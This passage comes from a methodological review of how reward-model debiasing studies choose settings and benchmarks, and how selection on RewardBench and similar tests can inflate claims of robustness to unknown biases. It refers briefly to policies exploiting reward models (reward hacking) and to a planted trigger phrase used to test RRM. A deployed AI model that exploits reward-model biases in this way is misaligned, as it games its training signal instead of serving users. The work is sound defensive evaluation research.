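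If benchmark scores did inform the choice of settings, luck would explain very little of Crome's 5.3-point lead over RRM on RewardBench. The standard deviation of the RewardBench average across three training runs was about 0.1 points for both methods, and sampling noise on the benchmark's 2,985 items adds roughly 0.7 points. Picking the best of five equally good versions would then inflate the score by less than a point. But the chosen settings might still suit the particular biases these benchmarks test, since both benchmarks would have informed the same choice.

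The language model that generates the synthetic pairs is also a setting, and it can have a large effect on the results. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open model Gemma-3-27B, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They present the weaker model as a robustness check, which is a good use of it, but at least half of the original lead depended on which model generated the pairs.

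Bharadwaj and colleagues describe an openly score-guided choice. They measured miscalibration, the share of test pairs on which the reward model disagrees with most human raters, using 100 pairs per bias. After separate fine-tuning for each bias, it changed as follows:

| | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
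| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

They then combined the training data for the three biases that had improved and reported the combined model's results on those three. Its miscalibration fell by an average of 12.2 points. For the separate models, the average fall was 6.9 points across all five and 14.4 across the three they kept, so most of the difference between 6.9 and 12.2 comes from which biases are in the average. The result for length could easily be noise.

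This matters less than it would in a paper about unknown biases, because Bharadwaj and colleagues name their targets and give the full results. But they didn't run the combined model on their existing test pairs for sycophancy and list formatting, which would have shown, with little extra work, what it does to biases left out of its training. The test wouldn't have been entirely fresh, since they had excluded these two biases after seeing poor results on them.

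The same question arises for newer methods that learn from examples of bias. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns that can fool a reward model. Its debiasing method uses selected patterns to find directions in the reward model's internal activations, then removes those directions from the weights that produce the score. A test of the method's resistance to unknown biases would have to use patterns that played no part in the edit.

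Studies can also reuse settings from earlier papers. For Crome, Srivastava and colleagues took the learning rate, the single training epoch and the threshold for filtering synthetic pairs from RRM. Liu and colleagues had chosen RRM's learning rate and number of epochs by grid search, but did not say which data they used. If they used RewardBench, the benchmark would also have influenced Crome's settings, even without further tuning on it. Neither paper gives any sign that this happened, and every model in the Crome comparison uses the same values, so the effect on the ranking would probably be small anyway.

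Of these four studies, Liu and colleagues' came closest to testing a fresh bias. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the chosen responses in the training data and trained both a standard reward model and RRM. They then added the phrase at random to some of a policy's candidate responses and counted how often each reward model picked one that had it. RRM did so less often, and it also resisted a planted emoji. As far as the paper describes, these biases weren't used to choose the settings. But they belong to the family that RRM was designed for, features that don't depend on the prompt. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user's opinion, does depend on the prompt, so success on a stock phrase is little evidence that RRM would resist it.

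### When the judge also picks the policy

The second round of selection is easiest to see in ODIN. The search grid for PPO, one of its two reinforcement learning algorithms, has 324 combinations of settings, although Chen and colleagues didn't finish all of them. They scored three checkpoints from each run by having GPT-4 compare its responses to LIMA's 300 prompts with those of the starting model. For each method, they plotted score against response length and picked the highest-scoring checkpoints at three lengths. GPT-4 then compared the chosen checkpoints from different methods on prompts from the same set.

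They had a sensible reason for the first part. GPT-4 tends to favour long responses, so comparing policies at equal length is fairer than comparing single scores. But the upper edge is a maximum over noisy measurements. Their score is

$$50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{n}$$

With 300 prompts, 40% wins and 30% losses, the score's standard deviation is about 4.8 points. The best of ten equally good checkpoints would score 7 points too high if their errors were independent, and 3 to 4 points too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.75. By comparison, Chen and colleagues attribute an improvement of about 2.5 points at the upper edge to a stricter PPO clipping setting, which limits how far each update can move the policy.

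Luck probably doesn't explain ODIN's advantage, though. The search over settings was larger for the baselines and included two extra tricks for controlling length, so selecting on noise should have helped them more. Eight students also compared the selected models, on 60 prompts per comparison, and preferred ODIN's at all three lengths.

Picking a policy by GPT-4's verdicts fits the choice to GPT-4's preferences as well as to the particular prompts. New prompts would reveal only the fit to the prompts, so detecting the fit to GPT-4's preferences requires a different judge, which the student ratings provide.

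*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is less clear about how its settings were chosen. It trains a reward model to compress each response into a compact representation, with a penalty for keeping information that doesn't help to predict preferences. The main comparison uses policies with "the optimal hyper-parameters (learning rate and kl penalty) under GPT-4 evaluation". This could mean that the settings were chosen using GPT-4's verdicts, which would involve a second round of selection, or only that GPT-4 judged the finished policies.

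Miao and colleagues also propose a way to choose settings without a judge. They noticed that responses which exploit the reward model tend to be outliers in its compact representation. To compute their indicator, they group the policy's responses into clusters, measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response by the starting model, and add up these distances weighted by cluster size. They treat a sudden rise in this sum as a signal to stop training.

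The indicator uses the policy's responses to test prompts but no judgments of them, so it can't directly fit the policy to a judge's preferences. But Miao and colleagues did use a judge in developing it, checking it against GPT-4's labels for known failures such as excessive caution, straying from the user's request and repetition. Other kinds of failure might not produce outliers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which develops the method further, uses a different distance measure but again relies on GPT-4 to identify responses that exploit the reward model.

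Even with fixed policies, a team can still choose which score to emphasise. Liu and colleagues trained policies on responses ranked by different reward models and reported several results for each:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval-2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval-2, raw | MT-Bench | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 33.5% | 41.1% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 8.39 | 1,559 |
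| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 8.44 | 1,722 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 8.31 | 1,723 |

ODIN beats standard training by 15 points on the length-controlled win rate but trails it by 4 points on the raw win rate. Full RRM comes first on AlpacaEval-2, but on MT-Bench it trails both ODIN and the version of RRM without ties. Liu and colleagues report all these figures, so readers can see how much the rankings depend on the choice of score.

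### What the benchmarks measure

RewardBench tests whether a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder successor with newly collected human prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that the newer benchmark has 1,865 cases in six subsets: factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties subset, each case has one good response and three bad ones.

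Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. The new prompts were meant to be harder, and choosing among four responses instead of two lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 25%, so the drop doesn't measure overfitting to the first benchmark.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests subtle errors and style. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes it as having about 1,330 items, each with one correct and one incorrect response in each of three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting. Comparing every correct response with every incorrect one gives nine pairs. The correct response has the plainer style in three of them ("hard"), the same style in three ("normal") and the more elaborate style in three ("easy").

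This design guards against reversed biases if researchers tune on the average over all nine pairs. A reward model that always prefers the plainer style would score 100% on the hard pairs and 0% on the easy ones, so tuning on hard accuracy alone could reward the same strategy that VQA-CP did.

*reWordBench* (2025) alters RewardBench's items in ways that should not affect the right answer. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark because it had not been released, and they count 28 types of change. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or a random web address. Others imitate natural noise, such as typos and paraphrases, and the rest apply only to code, maths or safety prompts. *reWordBench* found that the top models on RewardBench were all brittle under such changes.

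A team that tunes on one of these benchmarks needs separate items for the final test. *Beyond Rubrics*, which develops written evaluation guidance for language models acting as judges, makes its own split of RewardBench 2. It drops the Ties subset, sets aside 100 cases from each of the other five subsets for development and tests on the remaining 1,263. This prevents selection on noise in the test items, but the chosen settings can still fit the specific biases that the development and test items share. Neither the RRM paper nor the Crome paper describes such a split for RewardBench.

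Judging by ImageNet and Kaggle, years of public benchmark use may select for lucky results on particular test items less than one might fear. Slow leakage across the field is harder to dismiss, because once RewardBench became the standard test, other teams built on the methods that did well on it, as Crome built on RRM.

The tests also share material, so a paper that reports several of them has less independent evidence than it seems. reWordBench consists of altered RewardBench items, so anyone who has tuned on RewardBench has already used information about reWordBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) points out that RewardBench takes many of its pairs from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, which researchers often use to evaluate policies. Liu and colleagues report results on RewardBench, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Malik and colleagues collected new prompts partly to avoid this overlap.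 Overlap between tests is different from contamination, in which benchmark items appear in the preference training data.

### Do benchmark scores predict better policies?

Whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts results after policy training depends on the benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among top reward models, RewardBench score correlated negatively with those results. *RM-Bench* reports a strong positive correlation for its own benchmark, and Malik and colleagues report a high one for theirs.

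The negative correlation among the leaders could result from overfitting to RewardBench, a narrow range of scores at the top, or a benchmark that rewards skills of little use in policy training, and the correlation alone can't show which. The benchmarks' own makers measured the positive results before many teams had a chance to tune on those benchmarks.

A correlation across published reward models also doesn't show what happens when one team adjusts one model to raise its score. RRM offers a little evidence on that. With a 9-billion-parameter base model, it scored 3.5 points higher than standard training on RewardBench, and the length-controlled win rate of best-of-64 sampling rose by 22 points. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.2 and 13 points. Both measures rose each time, but the RewardBench gains gave little indication of how large the win-rate gains would be. The larger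 model's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning section fell by 4 points even as the policy improved on open-ended prompts.

Singhal and colleagues' length-balanced reward model for Stack lost accuracy on held-out pairs but still produced the better policy. This is a good reason to test the policy as well as the reward model, as all the studies in the table above do except Bharadwaj and colleagues'. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that training on examples built to fool the reward model improved both the reward model's robustness and the resulting policy.

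### How strong is the case for leakage here?

None of the four studies in the table measures selection leakage directly, because none runs the controlled comparison that language inference studies also lack. The case for leakage in reward models therefore rests on analogy with classifiers and on the practices these teams disclose.

ODIN and Crome both lose accuracy on held-out pairs while improving where the bias no longer holds, the same situation that led earlier researchers to select models on their test sets. The analogy is weaker in two other ways. Crome's RewardBench average varied far less between training runs than BERT's HANS score did, so picking a lucky seed should matter much less. The tilt towards long responses in preference data is also mild compared with the bias in Waterbirds. Neither difference limits how closely settings can be fitted to the specific bias being tested.

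## Which selection practices give honest estimates for reward models?

The most convincing way to support a claim about unknown biases is to choose settings on some bias families, test them on a family not used to choose them, and then test once on a new bias. Selecting settings on ordinary preference pairs or fixing them in advance can also give honest estimates, but often of a badly tuned method. Oracle selection gives an honest estimate only for the bias in the test, even with statistical safeguards.

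"Honest" here means that the estimate would be right on average for a bias that nobody had used to choose anything. The table compares the options:

| How the team chooses | What it assumes | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out preference pairs | New data resemble the training data | Nothing beyond the usual search | The choice favours weak debiasing |
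| Fixed settings, or none to set | One value suits every dataset | Almost nothing | Old test results may have shaped the value or the design |
| Criteria computed from training data | The criterion tracks robustness | Work to develop and check the criterion | It may fail on biases unlike those used to develop it |
| Scores on other bias families | New biases behave like those families | Test pairs for every family | The new bias may need different settings |
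| Oracle selection with few queries | The tested bias is the one that matters | Pairs that break that bias | The score says little about other biases |
| Reusable holdout or Ladder | Test pairs are independent draws from one source | A large hidden test set and someone to run it | The same as for oracle selection |

### Choosing without a challenge set

The validation dilemma makes accuracy on held-out preference pairs a poor thing to maximise, but it can still serve as a limit. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, use it this way. Their method leaves a trained reward model alone except for its last layer, a list of weights $w_r$ that turns the model's internal representation into a score. For each attribute on a predefined list, such as length, confidence or sycophancy, they find a direction in the representation that varies with the attribute. They then subtract some of the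 weight along that direction. If $u$ is a vector of length one pointing that way, the new weights are essentially

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_r - \lambda\,(u \cdot w_r)\,u$$

They pick the strength $\lambda$ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out pairs within a fixed limit. Because this rule allows some loss of accuracy, it doesn't automatically reject debiasing. It also needs no challenge set. When they combined several edits, average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. A baseline that fine-tuned the same models with RRM's procedure reached 56.8%.

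One weakness of the rule is that someone has to set the budget. Another is that it doesn't distinguish between removing the model's preference for an attribute and reversing it. At $\lambda = 1$ the edit removes all the weight along $u$, and any larger value makes the model prefer the opposite of the attribute, which would improve accuracy on the hard pairs. The result also concerns attributes that Liu and colleagues listed in advance. On a new dataset, their method uses the responses, but no preference labels, to decide which listed attributes to edit. This is reasonable as long as the paper discloses it, because a deployed system could do the same.

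Another option is to avoid tuning. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) presents a method for recognising images unlike the training data when there are unknown spurious correlations. The method needs no validation data to choose its settings. Utama and colleagues came close to this by using the same annealing value for every task.

A fixed value can be badly wrong for a new dataset, as the wide range of Clark and colleagues' penalty weights suggests. A team that borrowed one of those weights might get an honest estimate of a good method at that setting and wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work. The fixed value may also come from an earlier search on the same benchmark, as the "default" weight for learned-mixin+H did.

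A team can do some tuning without a challenge set by using criteria computed from training data. Utama and colleagues used the accuracy and confidence of their shallow model, and Honda and colleagues used the training objective on in-distribution data. For a reward model, a team could plant an artificial bias in the training pairs, as the RRM study did with a stock phrase, then look for a criterion that identifies settings under which the model resists it, and freeze that criterion before testing on real biases. This probably works best for real biases that are as easy to learn as the planted one.

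### Choosing on other biases

A team can also select models on data that break a different bias from the one in the final test. *OoD-Bench* (2021) similarly selects image classifiers on a validation set whose distribution differs from both the training and test distributions. It uses this method instead of leaving out each training domain in turn, because that multiplies the number of training runs and, with only two training domains, removes much of the training data.

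How much does a team lose by choosing on the wrong bias? Some results from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, give a rough idea. They trained BERT to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Models can often guess the answer from the claim alone or from the evidence alone, so Zhao and colleagues built a challenge set for each of these biases. They debiased BERT with a product of experts and varied the size of the bias-only model:

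| Bias-only model | Claim-only challenge set | Evidence-only challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 88.1% |
| BERT-tiny (smallest BERT tried) | 86.9% | 96.0% |
| BERT-base (largest BERT tried) | 89.8% | 93.9% |

The largest model was best for the first bias and the smallest for the second. A team that chose the model size on the claim-only set would have gained 5.8 points on the evidence-only set, where the best size gained 7.9. A team that chose it on the evidence-only set would have gained 4.4 points on the claim-only set, where the best size gained 7.3. Selecting on the wrong bias therefore kept about 60% to 73% of the possible gain.

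These biases come from one dataset and have much in common, so the loss could be greater between, say, length and flattery. The best figures are also slightly inflated by chance, because each is the highest of several averages over three runs. Biases can also conflict. On language inference, adding a bias-only model for negation words sometimes lowered accuracy on HANS, which contains no examples of that bias.

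Each family also needs enough test pairs to make the choice reliable, because a long search can fit a handful of examples by chance.

If a team cares about one known bias, oracle selection with separate test items is the natural choice. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* sets a separate intervention strength for each of five named biases. It tried 100 of the 16,807 possible combinations and used validation data to choose among them. The result is good evidence about those five biases.

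### The reusable holdout

Oracle selection can overfit to the particular test items, especially when each choice depends on earlier scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, reduce this risk by placing a program called Thresholdout between the researcher and the test set:

1. The researcher submits a model, and the program measures its accuracy on the training set and on the hidden holdout.
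2. If the two accuracies differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the training accuracy. The researcher learns only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so a researcher can't work out the holdout accuracy by testing many similar models. The number of queries the program can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them exceed the threshold.

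To show how an ordinary holdout can mislead, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 random features and labelled examples by coin flip, so that no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training set and the holdout, which had 10,000 examples each. A classifier built from 500 of these features scored over 63% on the holdout. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 features carried some real information, the researcher could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

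Debiasing makes this scheme harder to use. If the training set contains a bias that the holdout doesn't, the two accuracies will differ even without overfitting. In the invented example from the first section, standard training scored 80% on ordinary validation pairs and 65% on balanced ones, so nearly every query would use up some of the budget. But the theorem allows any comparison dataset, so a team could replace the training set with a second set of balanced pairs.

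A small search planned in advance does not need the reusable holdout. If a team trains $k$ models before anyone sees the holdout, the chance that any measured accuracy is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$ for $n$ independent pairs. With 12 settings and three seeds each, there are 36 models, and about 1,450 pairs would keep every score within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence. The reusable holdout's theorem would require roughly 180 million pairs for the same guarantee if every query used up budget. Dwork and colleagues say the parameter values in their proof are not intended for direct use, and their experiments worked with far less data, but the method is clearly meant for long searches in which each step depends on the last.

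### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard that reveals even less. It shows a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is one percentage point, a team can see only about 100 improvements, however many models it submits, so it gets little information it could use to fit the test items.

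With $k$ submissions and $n$ test items, the Ladder's worst-case error is at most proportional to $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. This bound barely grows as submissions accumulate, whereas the corresponding error on an ordinary leaderboard grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$. A second version calculates the required margin from the data. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each test item and requires an improvement of at least one standard error.

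Blum and Hardt attacked both an ordinary leaderboard and the Ladder by submitting random labels, keeping the submissions that scored well and combining them by majority vote. With 4,000 hidden labels, the ordinary leaderboard reported scores well above chance even though the combined labels were still random guesses, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the truth. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's leaderboard. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm but doesn't show that it reduces overfitting.

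A participant with several accounts can get around the restriction. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Research groups that publish what worked on a shared benchmark resemble one participant with many accounts. The Ladder also requires an organiser who keeps the labels hidden, but anyone can compute an exact score on a public benchmark such as RewardBench.

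### Why these tools don't protect against fitting one bias

Both tools are designed to keep the reported score close to the true score on the distribution the test items came from. They therefore reduce selection on noise, $M_T(j^*) - S_T(j^*)$, but not bias-specific fit, $S_T(j^*) - S_U(j^*)$.

In the earlier example with five debiasing strengths, true accuracy on $T$ rose by at least 2 points at every step. A Ladder with a margin of one point would release each improvement, and every score would be accurate to within the margin and sampling error. The team would then choose the highest strength, which does worse on $U$ than standard training.

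Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest adding noise to reported accuracies, as the reusable holdout does, instead of limiting the number of oracle queries. That would make oracle results more trustworthy, but only as measures of performance on a bias that was used for selection. To make claims about unknown biases, a team also needs to test on a second bias that it didn't use for selection.

### A nested test with five bias families

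Suppose a team has test pairs for the five biases that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It treats each as a separate family and wants to choose among 12 settings, with three seeds for each. The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold out one family, such as length.
2. For each setting, average the scores over the three seeds and the other four families. Choose the setting with the highest average.
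3. Score that setting once on length.
4. Repeat with each of the other families held out, then average the five held-out results.

The table gives invented gains over standard training, in points, for three of the settings. In this example, the other nine do worse on every family.

| Held-out family | Mild | Medium | Strong | Chosen on the other four | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +2 | +6 | +9 | Medium | +6 |
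| Formatting | +2 | +4 | +4 | Medium | +4 |
| Jargon | +2 | +1 | 0 | Medium | +1 |
| Sycophancy | +2 | +2 | −1 | Strong | −1 |
| Vagueness | +2 | +5 | +4 | Medium | +5 |

The held-out gains average 3.0 points. If the team had chosen the best setting for each family using results on that same family, the average would have been 4.4 points. If they had tuned and tested only on length, they would have reported a gain of 9 points.

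The inner choice must exclude the held-out family, as the sycophancy results show. The strong setting looks slightly better than the medium one on the other four families (4.25 against 4.0), but it harms performance on sycophancy. Including sycophancy in the choice would have hidden that risk.

This works only if the families are reasonably distinct. Padding an answer often makes it longer and vaguer, so tuning on vagueness pairs may also tune the model on length. The team could match the vagueness pairs on length, or treat the two biases as one family.

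#### The cost in training runs

If the method uses no information about any bias during training, the procedure needs only $12 \times 3 = 36$ training runs, because the team can train each model once and score it on all five families. Changing the held-out family changes only which scores go into the average. Tuning standard training just as thoroughly adds another 36 runs.

The cost is much higher if the method trains on examples of known biases, as the method of Bharadwaj and colleagues does. To imitate an unknown bias, a model must not train on the family used to score it. For each of the five held-out families, the team has to leave out each of the other four in turn and train on the remaining three:

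$$5 \times 4 \times 12 \times 3 = 720 \text{ runs}$$

Selection alone takes 720 runs. The team then trains the chosen setting on four families for each final test, which takes another 15 runs. The team can halve the 720 by saving and reusing models, because holding out length and validating on jargon leaves the same three training families as holding out jargon and validating on length.

Yu and colleagues also used fewer training runs in their domain generalization experiments. They searched with one seed and then trained two more copies of the best model, which took 12 runs compared with 60 for DomainBed's procedure. In the example above, a team could run each of the 12 settings once and retrain only the medium and strong ones. The team would then be choosing based on a single run of each setting, which is risky if scores vary between seeds as much as they did on HANS.

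Even with three seeds per setting, a run that does well on four families by luck may also do well on the fifth, which would make the chosen setting's held-out score slightly too high. Retraining the chosen settings with new seeds for the final scores removes this problem. In the example, that would take six more runs.

### How precise is the result?

Five families are too few for a precise estimate. The held-out gains of 6, 4, 1, −1 and 5 points average 3, with a standard deviation of 2.9, so the standard error of the average is $2.9/\sqrt{5} = 1.3$. With five values, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors each way, from −0.6 to 6.6 points. The method may be quite useful or may do nothing for the average bias.

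Adding test pairs hardly helps. If the true gains vary between families with standard deviation $\sigma_F$, and the gain on one family has sampling variance $v/n$ with $n$ pairs, then the average over $F$ families has

$$\text{standard error}^2 = \frac{1}{F}\left(\sigma_F^2 + \frac{v}{n}\right)$$

Adding more pairs shrinks only the second term. With 2,000 pairs per family and two models that are each about 70% accurate and make independent errors, sampling contributes about 2.1 to the observed variance of 8.5. Removing all of it would narrow the interval only to about −0.1 to 6.1. The rest of the uncertainty comes from differences between biases, so even millions of length pairs would not help estimate the gain on sycophancy. If the average and spread stayed the same, the team would need seven families for the interval to exclude zero and about eleven to estimate the gain to within 2 points.

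The interval is also approximate, because the formula treats the five results as independent, although they are not. Any two rotations share three of their four selection families, and the family held out in one is used to choose the setting in the other. All five also use the same trained models, so a baseline that scored low by chance would raise every gain.

Ordinary cross-validation, where models take turns being tested on parts of one dataset, has the same difficulty. *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (2016) cites a proof by Nadeau and Bengio that no general formula of the usual kind can estimate the variance of a cross-validation average without bias. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the effect on 2,047 tabular datasets and found that 95% intervals calculated in the usual way contained the true value only 55% of the time.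 Those intervals used a smaller multiplier than the 2.8 above, so the 55% figure doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason to think the interval from −0.6 to 6.6 is probably too narrow.

Better formulas exist for some cases. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) derives intervals that become exact as the dataset grows, if the learning algorithm is stable enough. But these intervals measure uncertainty about test error on examples, so the team couldn't use them to estimate how much its results would change with five different bias families.

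Another limitation is that the interval applies only to bias families like these five. Researchers test the biases they can name and write pairs for, and these are unlikely to be a random sample of all biases.

The 3.0 points also measure the procedure of choosing the setting on four families and applying it to a fifth. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) restates the matching result for cross-validation, that the average across folds is an unbiased estimate of how a procedure performs at the training size used. After the evaluation, the team can choose its final setting using all five families. That would be the medium setting, which has an average gain of 3.6 points, but 3.6 is not an honest estimate for a sixth family because all five influenced the choice.

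### Why a fresh bias is still necessary

Rotation protects the choice of setting from leakage, but not the design of the method. Suppose the team sees the loss on sycophancy, adds a step that discourages agreement with the user, and runs everything again. The gain on sycophancy rises from −1 to +4, and the average gain from 3.0 to 4.0. The code still holds out sycophancy in one rotation, but the team has used the earlier sycophancy result to design the method.

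A stronger final test uses a fresh bias that the team tests on only once. Ideally, someone else chooses the bias and writes the pairs. Before seeing them, the team hands over its finished method and baseline and agrees on which score it will report. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends a similar division for science in general, in which researchers form hypotheses on exploration data and confirm them on a holdout before publication. If the team changes its method after seeing the result, that bias becomes part of the development data, and the next version needs a new one.

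Testing on one fresh bias protects well against leakage but gives an imprecise estimate. If the five held-out gains are typical, the gain on a single new family could easily fall anywhere between about −6 and +12 points, so a good result might be luck and a bad one doesn't refute the method. The rotation estimates the average gain and its spread better, while the fresh bias can reveal whether the rotation's results depended on repeated redesign. Several fresh biases would be better than one.

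### Does honest selection waste information?

When building a product, it makes sense to tune on length pairs, because reward models are known to favour long answers and ignoring this would produce a worse model. In the example, a team worried mainly about length would gain 9 points with the strong setting and only 6 with the medium one. It should still check that the strong setting's loss on sycophancy is acceptable.

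The nested test withholds length only while estimating how the method would handle a bias like length that nobody had noticed. The developer still uses the other four families to make the choice, and can tune on all five before release.

The makers of a reward model tuned on length pairs can report its result on length. But the objection doesn't justify presenting that result as robustness to unknown biases, because a user who meets an unfamiliar bias won't have test pairs for tuning against it.

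### What a paper should report

Most of what readers need fits into a short table or appendix:

- **The data behind every choice.** This includes the checkpoint, the design variant and the source of any synthetic pairs, as well as the debiasing strength. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), for example, shows that a strength of 1 gave the best RewardBench accuracy in a sweep. Readers of such a sweep need to know whether it guided the choice or came afterwards.
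- **The number of settings tried.** Abandoned settings and earlier versions of the method count too, since they also gave the team chances to pick a lucky or well-fitted result.
- **Equal tuning for the baselines.** They should get the same number of runs, the same selection data and a comparable amount of training. *RewardExplainer* (2026) matches the last of these by fine-tuning its baseline on as many preference pairs as its debiased model, using ordinary pairs in place of the debiasing ones.
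- **Every seed.** Roth found that reporting the best of ten seeds raised AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks examples, by an average of 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect disappeared in datasets of 5,000 examples or more, but a challenge set with few templates can behave like a much smaller dataset.
- **Results under two selection rules.** One could be accuracy on ordinary preference pairs and the other the average over other bias families. If the first rule picked the mild setting in the example, the team would report gains of 2.0 and 3.0 points. It could add the oracle's 4.4, labelled as such, to show how much depends on knowing the bias.
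- **In-distribution accuracy of the same model.** A retrained copy can hide the cost, as it did on VQA-CP. General benchmarks are a useful addition. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that their combined model lost about 0.9% on RewardBench, and Fein and colleagues tested whether their debiased models stayed within 5 points of the originals on RewardBench 2. A margin of 5 points is too generous if the gain from debiasing is only 3.
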